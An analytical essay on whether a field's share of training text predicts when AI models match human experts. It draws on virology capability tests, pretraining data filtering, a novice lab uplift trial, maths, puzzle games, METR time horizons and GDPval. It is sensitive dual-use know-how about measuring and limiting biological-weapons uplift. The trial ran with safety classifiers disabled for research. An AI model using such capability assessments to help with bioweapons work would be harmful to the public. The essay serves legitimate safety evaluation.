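Little is published about dangerous technical work because governments classify weapons research, companies keep their processes private, and laboratory workers learn much of their craft by practice. If models learn mainly from text, they should reach human level late in such work, and the scarce documentation would protect the public for a time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) lists among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons specialised expertise and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down.

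Relevant text can be missing from a model's training data for different reasons. Some documents are secret, like the emergency procedures that reactor operators learn for their own plant. Developers deliberately remove others. Some skills have never been written down. A secret or removed document can help a model as soon as someone supplies it, but there is no document to supply for an unwritten skill. The best public evidence comes from biology and doesn't involve classified material.

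### Practical virology on paper

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT, 2025) to measure practical laboratory knowledge. *Biological weapons development*, a TakeOverBench web page that tracks scores on the test, describes the test as covering knowledge that is important for competent laboratory work but hard to find by searching the web. The test leaves out openly hazardous material.

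Each of the 322 questions describes an experiment, often with an image, and lists 4 to 10 statements. An answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. They answered questions in their own specialties and could use the internet, and Zhang and colleagues report that the virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Images don't seem to have been their main difficulty, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an expert score of 21.1% on the text-only questions.

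Under the strict scoring, a score of 22% can reflect much higher accuracy on individual statements. If a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time, with independent errors, the whole answer is right about 22% of the time (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.22). On the same assumptions, a model that scores 56% judges about 91% of the statements correctly.

Models passed the experts' average no later than 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that this score beat 94% of the experts. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored higher than every expert who had taken the test.

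Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 also covers Claude Mythos 5, which has the same parameters but fewer safeguards and is open only to approved users. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 56% on the VCT, just below the 57% of the earlier Mythos Preview. It treats any score at or above the experts' average as notable. The score measures what the underlying model knows, but public users of Fable 5 would often get less because its safeguards pass many biology requests to an older model. The newest Anthropic score in the table comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September.

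| Who took the test | Results published | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, average | 2025 | 22.1% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 2026 | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 47% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

Differences of a few points between the newest models mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55%. Scores also depend on how refusals are graded, and GPT-6 Astra's would be 63.1% if OpenAI counted every refusal as correct.

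These results count against a simple version of the scarcity argument, because the questions test knowledge that the web supposedly covers badly. The web may cover it better than the virologists thought, in theses, supplementary files and forum posts, or models may infer the answers from published biology. Nobody has counted the training documents relevant to each question, so the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

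The comparison also favours models somewhat, because a virologist knows a few methods well while a model has read about all of them, and because judging a list of statements is easier than noticing a fault at the bench. The VCT also can't show whether virology came later than law or medicine, since it didn't exist before 2025 and beating specialists is a higher standard than reaching a pass mark.

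### Unpublished procedures and results

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra come closer to isolating the effect of secrecy. For one test, PhD scientists wrote 52 laboratory procedures that they had used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps. For each procedure, they described three errors and the failed result, and the model had to find the fault. Another test has similar questions about errors in commonly published procedures. A third has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that people outside the field would be unlikely to have.

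| Material | Questions | Expert standard | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonly published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The standard for both sets of procedures is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The standard for the multiple-choice questions is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

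The model exceeded the expert standard on the unpublished procedures but fell short of it on the published ones, the opposite of what we would expect if publication were decisive. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and the expert groups were small, with 19 and 12 people. The unpublished procedures probably also resemble published ones, since laboratories share most of their methods, so a model trained on many similar procedures may have little trouble with them.

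The multiple-choice result is less clear. Astra seems to have refused 16 of the 60 questions and answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or 86%. That is above the expert standard, but the questions it refused may have been harder.

The result of a new experiment often can't be worked out from general principles, even when a procedure can. OpenAI had Astra predict unpublished measurements in three areas of biology, and Astra missed OpenAI's threshold in all three. In one, the model received about half the measurements of how small changes affect a well-studied human protein and predicted the rest. It scored 0.40 out of a perfect 1, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set these thresholds by judgement and a survey of 14 experts, so missing them doesn't show whether people would do better. On a different unpublished dataset, about RNA, Anthropic's Mythos 5 made better predictions than the 90th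 percentile of 57 human participants.

Unpublished data puts a model at a disadvantage only against people who have seen that data. In the RNA test, neither the model nor the human participants had access to the results. Insiders in a classified programme know results that were not in the model's training data, and no public test compares a model with them. Better reasoning won't make up for missing experimental results that can't be predicted from published science.

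### Removing text before pretraining

Researchers can measure the effect of public documents by removing them from the training text, but they can't easily measure the effect of secret ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested such removal for biology relevant to weapons. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, including one on unfiltered text. For the strictest filter, they used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on the hazardous topics, then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms.

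Filtering with a list of terms removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a short final stage on selected text. In another version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared almost half of them, so the list alone had also removed a good deal of ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on harmless facts that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The original questions are a poor test because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers therefore made two stricter versions. The first leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

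The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the original test. When the models rated answers separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the stricter multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated areas when they tested the models on 53 of the 57 MMLU subjects, common sense and reading.

Removing about one document in twelve from the training data eliminated most of the models' knowledge of one subject but left their knowledge of other subjects intact. Because every model trained on the same number of tokens, this is some of the best evidence that data share causes differences between fields.

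The filtered models were also slow to learn the removed topics, even when the researchers later trained them on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Models whose knowledge had only been suppressed after pretraining recovered it much sooner, so the filtered models evidently lacked the knowledge and weren't just failing to recall it.

In a further experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with false content, and added the result to the training text. They expected this to lower scores further, but it often raised them. They suspect that text in the style of biology helped the models guess, even though its facts were wrong, so a higher score on such tests may not mean that a model knows more.

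The effect of filtering largely disappeared when the models could read the information. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. They had kept the general ability to read technical passages and lacked only the facts. But the questions required little beyond reading, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model could plan or troubleshoot work in the field from documents alone.

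Some leading developers have mentioned filtering hazardous text out of pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. We therefore can't tell how much hazardous text the models with high VCT scores were trained on. Because the VCT leaves out openly hazardous material, a narrow filter might hardly affect a model's score.

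### Novices in a laboratory

Written tests can't show whether a model's knowledge is enough to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells, which together stood in for a longer procedure in virology. One group could use the internet but not language models, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off.

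The main outcome was completing all three central tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with models did, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The table compares these results with those of novices who took the VCT in Zhang and colleagues' study.

| Task | Novices without models | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|
| VCT questions | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

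Access to models raised novices' scores on written questions from far below the experts' average to slightly above it, but made no clear difference to how many finished the laboratory work. The two studies used similar models but different kinds of participants. Zhang and colleagues' VCT results came from ten people without a scientific background, who alternated between working with and without models.

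Models may still have helped in the trial. For growing cells, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) and reached it among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025). People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the later tasks, a larger proportion of people with models than without reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

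Too few people finished for the trial to reliably detect a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a useful one is still possible.

Unwritten skill is one explanation for the gap between results on paper and in the laboratory. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and watching someone work may teach things that are hard to put into words. But more than half of the people without models managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend heavily on skill learned from a mentor. Some unwritten skill may therefore be on video, which a model trained mainly on text would largely miss.

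The way participants used the models also limited how well they did. On one of the harder tasks, the models often gave wrong details that a novice couldn't spot. Four in ten people in the group with models never uploaded an image of their work. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so asking more questions might not have helped.

Novices failed to use all of the models' knowledge even on a written test of molecular biology, where Zhang and colleagues found that the best model scored 49.2% alone and novices with models scored 25.3%. A small gain in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the models lacked the knowledge. An expert who passed on the model's advice more accurately might have achieved more with it.

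Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with models beat those without on seven of eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology problem for which everyone had received the main published paper on the subject. Novices scored 53.4% on it with models and 58.2% without, a difference that could be chance. Much of the models' usual benefit may therefore have come from finding the right published source. This reading is tentative because some participants' instructions were incomplete and the models refused some requests.

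### How much time scarcity buys

The formula for crossing dates gives a rough estimate of the delay if models learn a subject only from text about it. If a filter removed 99% of that text from every training run, and training data grew by a factor of 3.7 each year, human level would arrive 3.5 years later. If the filter removed only 90%, the delay would be 1.8 years. These figures apply only to models that answer from memory, since a model that can search could still find any documents that remained online.

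Models may also work out missing knowledge from related published science, which would shorten the delay further. The experts who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that it reliably combined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced ideas they considered new. Such a model could probably fill a gap by combining published findings, but it would have more trouble if the missing knowledge could only come from an unpublished experiment.

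Anthropic's exercise on protecting a crop from disease shows how far such recombination can go in written plans. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using models, and some of the biologists specialized in plant disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than all three teams with one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. The samples were tiny, no team worked without a model, and nobody tested the plans. Still, access to published science through a model seems to have made up for much of the specialists' advantage.

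Anthropic gives less weight to impressive test scores because, in its experience, performance on real work tends to lag behind them. The laboratory trial fits that view. Scarce documentation probably delays models most where the work depends on physical skill or on arbitrary details that only insiders know. It delays them much less in troubleshooting, where general knowledge of biology often narrows down the answer.

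*Deep Ignorance* is the strongest evidence that missing text can limit a model's skill, but its models were small and didn't reason before answering. Their limited capacity would have made them miss many rare facts even if no text had been removed. A larger experiment could compare models trained on all the text with models trained without the hazardous documents, and with others trained without the neighbouring biology as well. If the gap from the first removal shrank as models grew but the gap from the second didn't, larger models would be inferring the missing knowledge from the remaining biology.

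## How well data share explains the order of crossing

Data share does not fully explain the order in which models reach human level in different fields. If it did, models would nearly always reach human level first in the fields with more text. The exact order is hard to determine because models can reach human level in many fields between one release and the next, but some exceptions, most strikingly mathematics, are too large for the gaps between releases to explain.

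### Crossings between two releases

A field can cross only when a new model comes out. OpenAI released the first GPT-3.5 models in March 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so any field that became ready between those dates appears to cross in March 2023.

The table shows the results of the delay formula for five of Wettig and colleagues' web topics, with training data growing by a factor of 3.7 a year. The assumptions are that every topic needs the same amount of text and that finance has enough by the start of May 2022.

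| Topic | Share of web text | Ready by the formula | First of the two models afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 7.5% | May 2022 (assumed) | GPT-4 |
| Health | 6.5% | June 2022 | GPT-4 |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | October 2022 | GPT-4 |
| Crime and law | 3.1% | January 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Industrial | 1.7% | June 2023 | Neither |

The first four topics become ready over about eight months but would all appear to cross on the same day. The industrial topic becomes ready three months too late for GPT-4, so its crossing would only show up with a later model, which could make its lag look longer than it is.

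Suppose that the first of two fields is equally likely to become ready at any point in a release interval of length *T*, and that the second follows after a delay *d* shorter than *T*. The chance that they cross in the same release is

1 − *d* / *T*.

For finance and law, *d* is 8.1 months. If their crossings are staggered by that much and releases are a year apart, the chance that both cross at the same release is about one in three. A single jump in general ability would make them cross together every time, so seeing them cross together favours the single jump by a factor of about three, which is weak evidence against a staggered sequence.

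Shorter intervals between releases allow a more precise test. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only 2.5 months after Opus 4.5. At the same growth rate, training data increases by a factor of 1.3 in that time, so two fields whose shares differ by more than that factor should reach human level at different releases.

The same two models also give reason to doubt that growth in training data can be used to predict when models reach human level. The length of software task they could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 5 hours to about 12. These estimates are very imprecise, but if the length really did more than double, a third more training text is unlikely to be the main reason.

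Researchers can recover some of the hidden order by interpolating between models' scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. The same method works for the professional examinations. GPT-3.5 was already at the medical pass mark. The pass mark for CFA Level I is 60% of the way from GPT-3.5's score to GPT-4's. For the bar exam it is 56 to 70% of the way, depending on the state, and for CFA Level II it is 90%.

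The exams that GPT-4 seemed to pass all at once form a sequence, but their order doesn't follow the amount of text in each domain. The first two CFA levels are far apart in the sequence even though they cover the same topics. The bar and CFA Level I are close together, although finance has more than twice as much web text as law. The fractions are rough because scores don't necessarily rise in a straight line and different teams ran the tests.

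### Mathematics and programming

Mathematics and programming make up very little of the web. Liew and Kato estimate that the two subjects account for about 0.3% of SlimPajama-DC, a filtered corpus. This figure is approximate because it comes from another team's filtering of a similar corpus, but other counts are also low. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) puts mathematics at under 1% of Common Crawl. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes 23.6 billion web documents with subject labels. Its filters select 21.6 million documents for mathematics and 42.7 million for programming, or 0.27% of the total. The filters also reject low-quality pages, so the full share must be higher.

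The two subjects together make up 0.3% of web text, a tenth of law's share. The delay formula predicts that they would cross 1.8 years after law, at about the end of 2024. The early results fit this prediction. When GPT-4 passed the bar exam, it scored below the 5th percentile in programming contests and near the middle in calculus.

Mathematics has since moved far ahead. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He worked with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

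No training document contained this proof, so training text could only have supplied methods and related theorems. Law and finance have much more web text than mathematics and no comparable achievement. However, they also have no famous open problems whose solutions a computer can verify, so it is hard to apply the same standard to all three fields. The proof is also far harder than passing an exam or matching an average professional.

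Mathematics is a clear exception if data share means share of the web, but less so if it means share of the training mixture. Code and mathematics make up 9.5% of the *Olmo 3* pretraining mixture. Under the formula, raising the share from 0.3% to 9.5% moves the crossing about 2.6 years earlier. If law kept its web share of 3.1%, code and mathematics would cross about ten months before law instead of 1.8 years after. Some models use a larger share. Code and mathematics make up nearly 38% of the web-heavy *K2-Horizon* mixture, and *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) describes a specialised model, Mify-Coder, whose training text was 78% source code and 10% mathematics.

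Data share predicts the order of crossing when it is measured in the training mixture, but this measure makes it a weaker explanation of that order. Developers gave code and mathematics more weight because they wanted models to be good at them, and they also invested in those fields in other ways. A high mixing ratio may therefore partly reflect this effort and not be the only cause of the results.

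### Puzzle games with almost no text

ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case for any version of the data explanation. It is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that humans could solve every game at the March 2026 launch, while frontier models scored under 1%.

By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. If training data grows 3.7-fold a year, it grows only 2.4-fold in eight months, and there was hardly any text about these games to begin with.

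How developers connect a model to the games also affects its score. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70% on the standard one.

The scores don't show what the developers did between March and November. Because a program can tell whether a player has won, developers could have built similar games and used reinforcement learning to train models on them. That would have given the models plenty of relevant practice, but it wouldn't appear in any count of web pages because it wasn't text. Otherwise, the gain came from a general ability to explore and infer rules. In either case, the field's share of the web did not predict how soon models would master it.

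### Task length and vision in nine benchmarks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time that human professionals need, that the model completes half the time. Its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

success = σ(β × log₂(*h* / *t*)),

where *h* is the time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is again the logistic function. METR's software tests give a β of about 0.6. At that value, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes succeeds on 98% of one-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks. A model with a horizon of 2 minutes would succeed on only 3% of tasks that take 100 minutes.

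In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended this approach to nine existing benchmarks.

| Kind of task | Time horizon of the best models | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, software, programming contests | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | From separate data, not directly comparable | About 20 months |

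In the first group, science and technology have at least four times as much web text as mathematics, yet the horizons are within a factor of about four of each other. Any effect of web share on these tests must have been small by 2025, or offset by something else.

Computer use was about two years behind. A shortage of writing about computers probably isn't the cause, since the web is full of guides to software. METR suggests that poor tools may have contributed. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the benchmarks, reports that inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in 75% of the failures it examined. Inaccurate clicks may not explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure instead of an image.

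Data share could still explain this lag if the data that matters is recordings of people using computers, rather than text about computers. A guide to a spreadsheet program names the menu to open but doesn't show where to move the pointer. Such text is plentiful, but recordings with every click labelled are probably scarce. By the delay formula, a two-year lag corresponds to a 14-fold gap in data. Nobody has measured the gap, so it would be easy to choose an estimate that fits the lag.

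Physical tasks show the same contrast between description and performance. Written instructions for making coffee are plentiful, but in a note METR published on the limitations of its original study, one of that study's main authors puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The differences between these groups are too large to be measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's software results, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, whereas the groups differ by a factor of 40 to 100.

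A ratio of horizons can still exaggerate how far apart two fields are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 software tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily outside that range, so raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If computer use follows the same curve, models with a horizon of two or three minutes there could catch up quickly.

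Task length also fails to predict difficulty in some fields. METR found that the length of a video had little effect on whether models could answer questions about it. On a set of freelance programming jobs, models' success did not depend significantly on price, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. Task length therefore can't serve as a general explanation, although it is a useful control in software.

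### Checkable answers and developers' effort

The fields in METR's leading group also all have answers that a computer can check, so they suit reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI looked for changes in the pace of progress on four measures: a general index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. Progress sped up on the first three when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Those models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as models without reasoning. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted.

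WeirdML showed no acceleration. It tests programming too, so a difference in the amount of text probably isn't the reason. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's unusual rules are responsible, because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The evidence is limited, since WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

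METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also separates tasks by how easy they are to grade. It reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

Models do worse when success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two such tests. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A lack of philosophy text probably doesn't explain the second result, because philosophers have published many arguments, though few of them come with a score.

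Models are also improving at tasks that are hard to mark. METR rated the best models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar".

Comparing benchmarks with everyday work in the same field keeps the subject, and so most of the relevant training text, roughly constant. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizon estimates based on benchmark scores with OpenAI and Google data on how their own staff use models. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

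Those ratios are almost as large as the gap between software and computer use. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index rather than measuring them on the same tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Real work also differs from benchmarks in several ways at once. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most jobs involve other people and draw on earlier conversations.

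The effects of checkable answers and developers' effort are hard to separate because developers prefer to invest where training works. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent pace in software to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that spending makes up a sizable part of the total. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

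Effort can also help in fields where marking is slow or expensive. Chen and colleagues' extra training improved an open model's score on materials problems, many of which ask for experimental results that no program can compute. This is one of the few cases where effort went into a field without easy marking.

### Work in 44 occupations

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers a much wider range of work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built it by asking professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and order clerks, and take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which.

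In the original *GDPval* results, experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's. A later conference poster on the test gives about 74% for the best model. The figures are comparable because both count ties, and they place the best models past parity with experts on this test.

An earlier figure of 12.5% for GPT-4o may not belong in the same series. Epoch AI explains that the public leaderboard reports a win rate and, separately, wins plus ties. The paper labels GPT-4o's figure a win rate, which it defines as how often experts preferred the model's work. The matching figure for GPT-5 is 39.0%, so OpenAI's models roughly tripled their win rate between 2024 and August 2025.

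Results varied considerably between occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues name government, retail and wholesale as sectors where the strongest models came close to parity, while every model did badly in some others. The wholesale tasks include those of sales managers and order clerks, and the retail tasks include those of pharmacists and private detectives. Order clerks surely have less written about them than lawyers do, so models can come close to experts without a large specialist literature.

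The ranking of occupations is too noisy to support detailed conclusions. Each occupation has only five of the 220 graded tasks, with nine comparisons per task. If a model matched the professionals half the time, chance would typically move its score in one occupation by 7 to 22 percentage points, depending on how much the verdicts on the same task agree. Experts also agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

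The failures have little to do with a lack of training text. Experts most often preferred the human's work because the model had not fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and a prompt telling it to check its files carefully raised its win rate by 5 points. Scores were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length and left out details such as where to find the data.

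However, GDPval probably understates the effect of data share. Its tasks come with the documents needed to do them, which reduces the need to recall facts from training. It also leaves out manual work and tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge or private software, where public text is scarcest. Among the remaining occupations, the amount of text may vary too little to have a visible effect.

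### Which explanation fits which field

The cases below differ in how much text they have and in what else they require.

| Task | Text on the web | Can a computer mark it? | Other demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | Little | Usually | Long chains of steps | Far ahead of most fields |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Almost none | Yes | Working out rules | Under 1% to 79% in eight months |
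| Operating a computer | Many guides | Usually | Vision, accurate clicks | Two years behind software in 2025 |
| Judging philosophical arguments | Plenty | No | Judgement | Below humans in 2026 |
| Li's most obscure facts | Almost none | Yes | Recall | 18% for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Translation through Fijian | Almost none | Partly | Writing the language | 0.29 out of 1, averaged over 53 models |

Data share correctly predicts the bottom two rows but not the top four. How easy answers are to mark explains the results for mathematics, the games and philosophy, but not for obscure facts. Obscure facts are trivial to mark, yet reinforcement learning barely helped models recall them.

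Task length and a need for vision don't explain models' performance on those obscure facts either, since a question about a founding year takes seconds to answer and requires no vision. Scarce text is the only one of these explanations that covers both obscure facts and Fijian. Both involve arbitrary details, such as Fijian nouns, that can't be worked out by reasoning.

This suggests that data share matters most in fields where people also have to spend a long time memorising. Data share predicts much less in fields where a model can practise and have its answers marked. Most professions require both memorised knowledge and skills that a model can practise this way. A tax adviser, for example, must know the current rates and be able to apply them, so data share should matter more for some of the job's tasks than for others.

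### A regression on crossing dates

These six cases can't establish how large each effect is, because they were easy to pick for their contrasts. A direct test would take many fields and fit

crossing date = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(share) + *c* × (easy to mark) + *d* × log₁₀(task length) + *e* × (needs vision or action) + *f* × (developers' effort).

The coefficient *b* is the change in crossing date, in years, for each tenfold increase in data share. If training data grows by a factor of 3.7 a year and only share matters, *b* should be about −1.8. If whole fields behave like the skills in Liu and colleagues' two-task experiment, it should be about −0.5. If only general ability matters, it should be close to zero.

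GDPval could supply the dates when models reach human level, defined in every occupation as winning or tying 50% of comparisons with human work. The five graded tasks per occupation are too few for this, but the full collection has at least 30. Essential-Web could supply each domain's share of the text, since it labels pages by subject, down to narrow ones, using a library classification. It also labels document type and depth of reasoning, so researchers could count pages that demonstrate a skill separately from pages that only mention it.

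The analysis would need to treat each crossing as an interval, from the last model that failed to the first that passed. Otherwise, fields that crossed in the same release would count as simultaneous. It would also need to include fields where models have not yet reached human level, and record their crossings as later than today. Dropping them would remove many of the fields with the least text and make the effect of data share look smaller.

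Developers' effort is the hardest factor to control for. Closed laboratories don't publish their training mixtures or reinforcement-learning tasks, so researchers would have to estimate effort from open models or from the number of public benchmarks in a field. Data share may also affect effort, because developers may invest more where plentiful text has already made models good. In that case, controlling for effort would remove part of the effect being measured. Reporting *b* with and without this control would at least show how much the estimate depends on it.

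About 40 fields, slightly fewer than the number of occupations in GDPval, would be enough to distinguish a *b* of −1.8 from one of −0.5. This assumes that shares typically differ from the average by a factor of about three, that crossing dates scatter by a year around the fitted line, and that the controls account for half the variation in log share.
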